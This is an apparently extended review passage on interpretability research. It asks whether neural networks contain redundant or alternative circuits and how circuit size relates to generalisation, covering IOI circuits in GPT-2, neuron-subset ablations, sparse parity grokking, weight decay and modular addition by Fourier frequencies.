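Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that overlaps little with the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* trains a mask over edges, much as Edge Pruning does, and adds a penalty for edges that an earlier circuit already uses. On the IOI task, it found two circuits in GPT-2 with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each predicted the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their union, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty runs of the search produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges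 appeared in all of them.

Each circuit is enough on its own and they share few edges, which suggests two pathways. But when the researchers removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The shared edges may have been essential, or the thousands of other active edges may have interfered. The search also favoured circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour, so the drop in accuracy is partly a result of how the circuits were chosen. Testing the circuits in isolation would therefore give a count of two pathways, while removing the first and checking whether the second takes over would give a count of one.

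The paper also describes a circuit of three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a late attention head, and from that head to the output. The circuit alone is right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two brings it down to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model favours the wrong name.

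Whether the three edges are necessary depends on what counts as one task. On the full IOI task, removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52%, and searches that had to avoid them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But searches that treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks found sparse, accurate circuits without them.

The paper explains these alternatives with a combinatorial argument. It assumes that each edge adds a small amount to an answer's score, so that a circuit's score is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Even 40 edges have about a trillion subsets, and their sums all fall within a limited range, so many are nearly equal. Circuits with nearly equal sums make the same prediction as long as the right answer leads by a large enough margin. The argument does not depend on what the network has learned, so any large network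 should have many alternative circuits, whether it memorises or generalises.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, made exhaustive testing possible in language models by first narrowing the search to 12 neurons. The work built on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether different neurons could have the same effect.

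Yavuz measured effects on the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen alternative. A preliminary study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

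The two interventions disagree because these neurons are nearly constant. Their typical activation was 2.53, with a typical deviation of only 0.12 from each neuron's own average. Setting them to zero removes a constant that the rest of the model relies on, while resampling preserves it. The neurons matter to the model, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. A count based on zero ablation would not have revealed this distinction. For eight of the ten questions, Yavuz found two non-overlapping subsets that each had at least half the effect of the full group.

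The main study used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model has to identify an intermediate answer, or bridge, in this case Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and tested three models with one to two billion parameters. Each model answered only about half of the questions well enough for them to be included. For each included question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In most cases the model then ranked the bridge above the right answer. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

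A flipping subset is a group of neurons that changes the model's preference when overwritten. It is minimal if no smaller group within it does the same. Suppose overwriting neurons 1 and 2 together flips the answer, but overwriting either alone does not. Then {1, 2} is a minimal flipping subset, and {1, 2, 3} is not, because it contains {1, 2}. If {4, 5, 6} is also a minimal flipping subset, then {1, 2} and {4, 5, 6} form a disjoint pair, because they share no neurons.

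| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of the smallest flipping subset | Flipped chains with a disjoint pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely needed to change the answer, and in more than half of the flipped chains, two separate parts of it could each do so. Such a pair shows two ways to push the model away from the right answer, whereas redundancy in the hypothesis means having a spare pathway to the right answer. If the model had a spare pathway to "Scar", disturbing one group of neurons should have been less likely to flip the answer, so redundancy could lower the number of chains with such pairs.

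Disjoint pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. The number of neurons needed to overcome a larger margin may explain much of this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and 12 neurons are enough for two groups of five. With a margin of 4, a flip takes nine neurons, so two flipping groups must overlap. In general, if effects add up exactly, a disjoint pair can exist only if the full group's effect is more than twice the margin.

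The effects in Yavuz's experiments were close to additive. The full group's median effect was 1.5 times the margin in Qwen3-1.7B and between 1.8 and 1.9 times in the other two models, which is consistent with Qwen's lower count of disjoint pairs. The count may therefore reflect the strength of the intervention relative to the margin more than how the model is organised.

The finding concerns confidence rather than generalisation. Yavuz included only questions that the models answered correctly, so the data cannot show whether the number of alternatives predicts errors. Yavuz also chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and several chains appear in the data for more than one model. The paper is a single-author preprint with at most 11 chains per model. The treatment of ties also affected the results, since no longer counting them as flips reduced Qwen's number of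 chains with disjoint pairs from four to three.

Yavuz's results on transfer are relevant to the consistency version of the hypothesis. The same subsets were strongest when the question was rephrased, but the 12 neurons chosen for one chain had little effect on others, reducing the margin by a median of 9% to 18%. The models thus seem to rely on different neurons for different questions of the same form, even though they answer all of them correctly. This may be because the questions involve different facts, and the results don't show whether the step that combines two facts is shared.

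### Whether the alternatives do the same thing

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether a network's many circuits for one task are interchangeable versions of one computation or work differently.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given a string of unrelated words, followed by the first five again, and has to output the word that followed them the first time. They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and on a mixture. With three samples per condition in each model, this produced 75 circuits.

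The average overlap between circuits from different bands, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from repeating the search on new samples, and very little came from word frequency.

Despite these differences, the circuits performed alike. A circuit extracted from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

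Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to look up the answer in a table memorised during training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Circuits for these two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

In this control experiment, the circuits for the memorised table had 29 to 47 edges, while those for copying, a rule that works on new prompts, had 73 to 91. The comparison is not entirely fair, because an edge count ignores the weights inside each component, where the table is probably stored. The result still bears directly on the size version of the hypothesis, because it shows that memorisation can look simpler than a general rule when simplicity is measured by counting edges.

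In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether circuits are stable enough to serve as technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the scoring method, type of ablation, evaluation metric and threshold. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 3,218 of the circuits were distinct. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less.

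To find out whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked whether they were right and wrong on the same examples. They agreed 60.3% of the time, but two unrelated circuits that are each right on some fraction of the examples also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 59.7%, so κ was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and offers this as a reply to Makou and colleagues.

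The two studies compared different kinds of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one method with one threshold per model, and nearly all their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. They are too inaccurate to count as circuits that reproduce the behaviour, so their disagreement is unsurprising. The largest circuits, with 10,000 edges, were far more accurate and agreed on up to 92% of examples. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, but when circuits make few errors, kappa depends on whether those errors coincide.

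The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and that each model's circuits had an average accuracy between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% of examples at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher, so the reported agreement is about what unrelated errors would produce. The circuits may do the task equally well and still fail on different inputs.

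Another of their tests swapped the model's internal state between prompts from different frequency bands, and the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the larger models. The swap worked best in the last few layers, where the state already contains the answer. This shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but two different computations could also produce answers in the same format.

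The strongest evidence for a shared computation is therefore the transfer of edges between bands, but it comes from one method and mostly from one task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to compare only accurate circuits, found by several methods, on inputs where the circuits make enough errors to tell them apart.

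### Whether a count describes the network

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why repeated searches find different circuits. The search may be unstable, the network may contain several overlapping minimal circuits, or it may have separate mechanisms for the same task. Only the last is the redundancy that the hypothesis describes, and they note that establishing it would require targeted ablation of several circuits. Their own ablations give little sign of it, since no separate pathway took over when they removed a single circuit. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the others. The same test could give a different result in networks with parallel copies of one rule, such as those trained on modular addition.

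Circuit size also depends on the procedure used to find the circuit. In Mahale's study, circuits for the same task in the same model ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so a twofold difference between two networks is small by comparison. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompt accounted for about 79% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale.

A pathway count therefore depends on the network, the task, the set of candidate components, the type of ablation and the standard of success. Yavuz likewise notes that the minimal subsets of the 12 neurons are minimal only within that selection. Researchers could hold everything but the network fixed, compare counts across networks and relate them to test error, but none of these studies did so.

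The Pythia series comes closest to such a comparison, and its results do not favour the hypothesis. The smallest model copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on word frequency, and repeated searches on the same frequency band found circuits with an average overlap of 0.79. The largest model copied correctly at least 93% of the time, and the average overlap was 0.39. So the model with more alternative circuits was much better at copying new sequences. However, the largest model also has about 60 times as many edges for a search to choose from, which could explain the lower overlap even if both models copy in the same way.

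## Sparse parity and the shrinking of the active network

If the size version of the hypothesis is right, a network's circuit should shrink as the network moves from memorising to generalising. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tested this by counting the active neurons in the same networks throughout training. The number fell as the networks began to generalise, which is the clearest evidence for the size version.

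Merrill and colleagues used sparse parity, the task from the description-length example, in which the label is the product of three hidden bits out of 40. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples and tested it on 100 others. Training used SGD with a weight decay of 0.01, which penalises large weights, and was repeated with five random seeds.

They measure circuit size by effective sparsity. To calculate it, they rank the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and delete them one by one, starting with the smallest. The effective sparsity is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that still reproduces every prediction of the full network on a chosen set of inputs. Despite the name, a lower number means a sparser network.

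Training accuracy reached 100% early, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100% as effective sparsity fell by orders of magnitude. The five networks ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 active neurons. Counting active neurons requires only the training inputs, so an experimenter with no test data could have seen the transition.

The size of the drop depends partly on the measure. Because every prediction has to match, a few borderline training examples can keep many neurons in the count while the network is memorising. The ranking is also somewhat arbitrary, since doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight changes its rank but not what the network computes. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from hundreds of neurons to six.

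### Where the small circuit comes from

The final circuit forms from neurons that were almost inactive during memorisation, rather than from trimming the memorising circuit. Merrill and colleagues tracked the weights of the neurons that ended up in the active network, of all the other neurons, and of a random group as large as the active network. The three groups had similar average weights until shortly before the transition. Then the weights of the future active neurons grew rapidly, while most of the others decayed towards zero. The neurons that dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out.

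At the transition, the small group of neurons began to reproduce the full network's test predictions on its own, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so. The hundreds of other neurons therefore did not contain an adequate backup. Only this part of the experiment bears on redundancy, because effective sparsity measures only size.

The dense network may also have done more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Before grokking, test accuracy was near zero for division but well above chance for addition. The addition accuracy matched the share of test questions that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set. If 3 + 8 was in the training data, for example, the network could also answer 8 + 3. They concluded that the network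 was already using the fact that addition is commutative. The parity networks showed no such partial success, but a dense circuit is evidently not always a pure lookup table.

### Why the networks did not find four neurons

A simple network for three-bit parity gives each of the eight possible bit combinations its own neuron. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2), for instance, is active only for (+1, +1, −1), and its outgoing weight is negative because the product of those bits is −1. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a network with six neurons. Four of them detect the combinations with a positive product, and two broader ones cover two negative combinations each. Each broad neuron also responds to one positive combination, but the detector for that combination outweighs it. The trained networks always had six or eight active neurons, and from these sizes alone Merrill and colleagues speculate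 that training finds variants of the two designs.

An even smaller network exists. Let X be the sum of the three bits. Four neurons, one of which always outputs 1, are enough to compute

f(X) = 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

| X | Bits equal to −1 | Product of the bits | f(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 1 + 4 − 4 − 0 = +1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = −1 |
| −1 | 2 | +1 | 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
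| −3 | 3 | −1 | 1 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1 |

None of the five networks found this solution. Training made the circuits small, but not as small as possible, and the larger circuits still generalised perfectly.

A short calculation suggests why. Weight decay penalises squared weights, whatever the number of neurons. Rescaling each neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large leaves the function unchanged and makes the penalty as low as it can be. With biases included, the squares then add up to 18 for the four-neuron network above. They add up to only 16 for an eight-neuron network whose neurons have the form ReLU(±x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ − 1) and outgoing weights of ±½. Another four-neuron network also comes to 16:

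1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(1 − X)

The penalty can therefore be the same for four neurons as for eight. It also doesn't discourage exact copies, because replacing a neuron with two identical ones, each with the original's weights divided by √2, changes neither the output nor the penalty.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves a related result for networks that raise each neuron's input to the power k, the number of hidden bits, instead of applying a ReLU. The theorem is about the margin, a measure of how clearly a network of a given total weight separates the two classes. The best possible margin is the same for every width from 2^(k−1) neurons upwards (four when k = 3). In any network that reaches it, every active neuron uses only the hidden bits. So the theorem determines which inputs the neurons use, but a network with forty neurons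 can reach the same margin as one with four.

The design with one neuron per combination poses a problem for the consistency version of the hypothesis. Exactly one neuron is active for each input, so two inputs with different hidden bits share no active neurons. At the level of single neurons, the network uses eight different circuits for one task, yet it gives the correct answer on every possible input.

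Training may also need a large network to find a small circuit, so evidence that small circuits generalise is not a reason to train small networks. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) analyses parity networks in which each neuron starts connected to a few random inputs. Few neurons start with the right connections, and a wider network is more likely to contain some. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction that learns the task with a number of neurons proportional to k if the gradients are very precise. With coarse gradients, the simplest version of the construction needs on the order of D^(k−1) neurons for D input bits, or about 1,600 for Merrill and colleagues' task, up to a constant factor.

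### Weight decay as a common cause

Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once the training error is almost zero. But weight decay could also cause the network to generalise, in which case the small circuit would accompany generalisation without contributing to it. They saw the same pattern with a weight decay of 0.001, and with four hidden bits instead of three, but they report no runs without weight decay.

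Later experiments confirm that weight decay affects when and whether networks generalise. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored the original value and continued training. They did this at thousands of points in 70 training runs, 24 of them on Merrill and colleagues' parity task. Early in the plateau between memorising and generalising, these pulses had no consistent effect. Later in the plateau, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger increases made the network generalise earlier and stronger decreases made it generalise later.

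*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested permanent changes to weight decay in a small network that learns the last digit of a sum. The network grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a simple physical model of a magnet, many neurons became inactive as the network grokked. With no weight decay and standard starting weights, the network neither became sparser nor grokked. This would be expected if the small circuit were necessary for generalisation, but also if weight decay caused both the sparsity and the grokking.

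Separating the two explanations requires networks that generalise without weight decay, which for some time seemed hard to get. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for example, reports that a transformer did not grok modular addition without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many such failures to rounding errors. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Eventually the correct class's score on an example is so large that rounding removes the other classes' scores from the calculation, the gradient for the correct class becomes zero, and learning stops.

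Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that converts scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked sparse parity and modular addition without any weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. Grokking sparse parity therefore requires neither weight decay nor an overall shrinking of the weights. But they did not count active neurons. If the active network also shrank in their runs, weight decay could not be the common cause of that shrinking and of generalisation. If it stayed dense, the claim that circuit size predicts generalisation would lose its best example.

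### Small circuits that do not predict better generalisation

The delay itself replicates well. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) found it using ordinary SGD on parity tasks of 50 to 400 input bits and shortened it by changing the optimiser. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated Merrill and colleagues' parity experiment with 20 runs per configuration and the same measure of circuit size. The standard network fitted the training data by epoch 70 and the test data by epoch 137, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

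Leon then added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain, in various combinations. Two of them produced most of the effect. One adjusts each neuron's threshold so that the neuron is active on a target share of inputs, and the other keeps only the strongest 35% of connections. With just these two, the network reached perfect test accuracy by epoch 22 and ended with about seven active neurons. Leon concludes that networks grok faster when they form a small active subnetwork.

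The individual configurations support this less clearly. Two ended with seven active neurons, but one reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 17 and the other at epoch 66. A configuration with 24 active neurons reached it at epoch 36, slightly before one with six. Consistency did not track the speed of generalisation either. Two configurations both reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 17, but the sets of active neurons for inputs with different labels had an average overlap of 0.93 in one and 0.49 in the other.

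The pattern also depends on the task. Leon's second task had four clusters of points in 40,000 dimensions and some wrong training labels. Networks that generalised perfectly on this task still used nearly all of their 1,000 neurons. Each neuron responded to fewer inputs than in networks that only memorised, so the circuit for a single input may have shrunk even though the circuit for the whole task apparently did not. Parity may be an especially favourable case because its rule depends on so few inputs. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) argues that learning sparse features can make generalisation worse when the task lacks a sparse structure.

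Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, present the most direct challenge. They changed how widely a network spreads its computation while keeping the data, starting weights and weight decay the same. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. Weight decay shrinks all neurons' weights, so the weights of neurons with small gradients fall towards zero. Sager and colleagues rescaled each neuron's gradient to the same size across the layer, without changing its direction.

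They measured the spread by participation, which is (Σaⱼ)² / (n·Σaⱼ²), where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons in the layer. Participation is 1 when all neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 0.1 when a tenth of them do and the rest have outgoing weights of zero.

On a parity task with 20 bits and about 2,000 training examples, equal gradients raised participation from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. With about 300 examples, participation rose from 0.08 to 0.89 and test accuracy fell from 100% to 98.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between the three runs. The networks with higher participation were also more robust to random deletion of neurons. The networks generalised without a delay in this set-up, so the result is not evidence about grokking.

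High participation doesn't rule out a small circuit, because a few neurons in an evenly spread layer might be enough to perform the task. Sager and colleagues give no pruned circuit sizes for parity, but they do for modular addition. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, they deleted neurons until test accuracy fell to 95%. An average of 73 neurons remained after ordinary training and 171 after training with equal gradients. Both kinds of network had started at 99.8% accuracy. Only 18 neurons remained after a third training method, but those networks had started lower, at 97.2%.

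Sager and colleagues also compared six training methods in networks with 256 neurons per layer. Ranking the methods by average circuit size and by average test error gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33, in the direction the size version predicts. But a network that starts closer to 95% accuracy can lose fewer neurons before it falls below that level, which makes the circuits of less accurate networks look larger. Pruning each network to two percentage points below its own accuracy instead lowers tau to 0.2. With only six methods, unrelated quantities would often produce values as large as these.

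## Modular addition and its parallel copies of one rule

Networks that learn sparse parity generalise once their active part has shrunk to a handful of neurons. Networks that learn modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, also become simpler as they generalise, but they end up with several pathways that apply the same rule to the same sum. These networks get practically all new sums right, so redundancy is not a reliable sign of memorisation.

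### Addition by rotation

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap around, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible questions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network fitted the training questions early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. The researchers then worked out how the network computes its answers.

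The network treats addition as rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. Adding b turns the point by a further 2πkb/113. The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines, and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for the sine. The last layers compare the result with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives c a score proportional to

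cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network computes this cosine for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) replicated the result for the same modulus and generalised it to other mathematical groups.

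Each of the five frequencies can be regarded as a pathway, since each computes the same sum by the same rule. The pathways run mostly through different neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each respond almost entirely to one frequency and affect the answer scores through that frequency alone. But the pathways are not fully separate, because all five use the same embedding (the table that turns numbers into activations) and two of the four attention heads amplify all five. An experimenter would therefore find five nearly separate pathways by counting neurons but not by counting attention heads.

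The network also applies all five frequencies to every question, so it is both highly redundant and highly consistent. The loose form of the hypothesis does not distinguish between these two properties.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

One frequency would be enough with exact arithmetic, but it scores the right answer only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, above the closest wrong answers. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, and frequency 14 gives it a score of 1. The same frequency gives 0.998 to 15 and 112, which are both 8 steps from 7 modulo 113, so a small amount of noise could make one of them score higher than 7.

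Frequency 35 gives those two rivals a score of −0.99, so adding it rules them out. The closest rivals are then 23 and 104, each 16 steps from the right answer, with a total score of 1.955 out of 2. Frequency 52 gives both of them −0.65. The table continues the calculation, with every frequency weighted equally. The margin is the gap between the right answer's total score and that of its closest rival.

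| Frequencies | Right answer | Closest rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 42, 52 | 4 | 3.006 | 0.99 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.590 | 2.41 |
| Five copies of 14 | 5 | 4.992 | 0.008 |

Five different frequencies give a margin about 300 times as large as five copies of one frequency. Each frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another. Combining frequencies therefore helps for the same reason as combining pathways in the averaging argument, because their errors differ.

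Whether the five frequencies count as redundant depends on whether they are scored by accuracy or by margin. By the same calculation, any four of them still put the right answer first, with a margin between 0.76 and 1.46, so no single frequency is necessary for accuracy, which is typical of backups. But the drops in margin from removing each frequency alone add up to 6.3, while removing all five together lowers the margin by only 2.4. The ratio of the joint drop to that sum is well below 1, which is typical of parts that depend on one another. When Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies from the real network, the loss, which reflects the margin as well as accuracy, rose significantly each time.

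They trained four more networks that differed only in random seed. Each learned the same algorithm with its own set of frequencies. The second-to-last column sums the coefficients they report for how strongly the neurons express each frequency.

| Network | Frequencies | Sum of coefficients | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | about 260 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | about 350 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
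| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | about 600 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | about 350 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | about 350 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The networks have three to five pathways, one for each frequency, and their test losses are nearly the same. These losses are so small that the comparison cannot show whether the number of pathways matters when generalisation is harder. The results do suggest that a network with fewer frequencies needs each one to be stronger to reach the same loss, although only one network had three frequencies and only one had five.

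Sager and colleagues changed the number of frequencies more directly, in networks that add modulo 31. They ranked the frequencies by strength in the first layer and measured accuracy after keeping only the strongest ones or removing them. Networks trained with equal gradients for all neurons relied on more frequencies than ordinary networks did. Both kinds were equally accurate before any frequencies were removed, so relying on more frequencies need not reduce generalisation.

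### Two kinds of surplus during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies in the trained network, they could look for them earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rule develops. Excluded loss is the loss on training questions when the key frequencies are removed from the scores, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

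For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data and did not use the frequencies it later relied on. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the rule during this period, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights dropped sharply.

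In the middle period, the network could answer the training questions either from memory or with the partly built rule, but the two methods gave different answers to new questions. The later improvement came from removing the memorised part, which fits the redundancy version of the hypothesis. Deleting every component outside the five frequencies reduced the finished network's test loss by another 70%, so some of the memorised part was still there.

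The five frequencies remained, however. Tracking only the total number of pathways would miss the difference between surplus pathways that disappear and those that stay. The network generalised when it lost the pathway that disagreed with the others on new inputs, and the remaining pathways, which agreed, did no harm.

### Competition by efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why training removes one and keeps the other. It uses "circuit" more loosely than usual, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into answer scores. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Larger scores lower the training loss by making correct answers more confident, while weight decay penalises the norm. When several circuits fit the training data, training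 with weight decay should therefore strengthen the more efficient ones and weaken the others.

On this account, grokking occurs when a network has both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. Gradient descent adjusted how much each table contributed. Generalisation came late when the correct table was efficient but slow to learn. When the correct table was made less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow at the same speed, the delay disappeared.

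The amount of data should affect which circuit is more efficient. A general rule already covers any new example, so its efficiency stays the same as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to add something for nearly every example, so it needs a larger norm to give the same scores. This resembles the description-length argument, in which a table of answers modulo 113 grows by about 6.8 bits per example while the rule stays the same length. The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and weight decay should favour memorisation below that size.

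To check this, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained memorising networks on random labels, which have no pattern to generalise, and generalising networks on large datasets, keeping only those in which the cosine terms made up over 95% of the size of the scores. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, but the generalising networks did not. However, the runs varied a great deal, and the most efficient memorising circuits were more efficient than some generalising ones.

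### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise without seeing any new or contradictory data, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training them on a small part of the same set. When that part was below the critical size, the memorising circuit became the more efficient one. Test accuracy then fell, in many cases almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

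Test accuracy changed sharply with the size of the remaining dataset but hardly at all with the strength of weight decay. This is a more specific prediction than saying that weight decay helps. The strength of weight decay should affect how fast the network changes, but efficiency alone determines which circuit training favours. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks tested.

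Near the critical size, a network might keep both circuits at similar strength and so reach middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six ended in this state, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Others were in it temporarily, including one with 1,532 training examples that remained at about 55% for ten million epochs before generalising fully. They speculate that such networks develop a series of generalising circuits, each more efficient but slower to learn than the last.

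The experiments did not find a single critical dataset size. Some networks that started from a fully generalising solution settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights reached a similar level with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

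Efficiency is not a count of pathways or neurons. In this theory, a network with three frequencies and one with five both have "the generalising circuit", because the term covers every implementation of the cosine rule. Varma and colleagues suggest that different sets of frequencies may differ in efficiency, which would explain some of the variation between runs. Judging by the sums of coefficients above, more frequencies could make a network more efficient, which is the opposite of what one would expect if less redundant networks were more efficient.

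Ungrokking would be a good test of the hypothesis because the two networks being compared have the same architecture and most of the same training history, and can have the same weight decay. An experimenter could count the neurons and pathways in a generalising network, train it further on a smaller dataset until it memorises, and count again. The ungrokking experiments report accuracy but not these counts.

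### When weight decay favours copies

The efficiency theory can also be applied to copies of a single circuit. Varma and colleagues assume that a circuit's output grows as its norm to the power κ. In a plain ReLU network without biases, κ is the number of layers, because doubling every weight doubles the output once per layer. They prove that when several circuits give the same scores on the training data, the best allocation is to give all the weight norm to the most efficient circuit if κ is at least 2, and to give every circuit a share if κ is below 2. In their simulation, κ was 1.2 and the memorising table needed twice the norm of the generalising circuit, so at the optimum the table contributes an eighth as much to the output.

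The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose weight decay permits a total squared norm of S. One circuit that uses all of it produces an output proportional to S^(κ/2). If k identical copies share it equally, each has a squared norm of S/k, and together they produce

k · (S/k)^(κ/2) = k^(1 − κ/2) · S^(κ/2)

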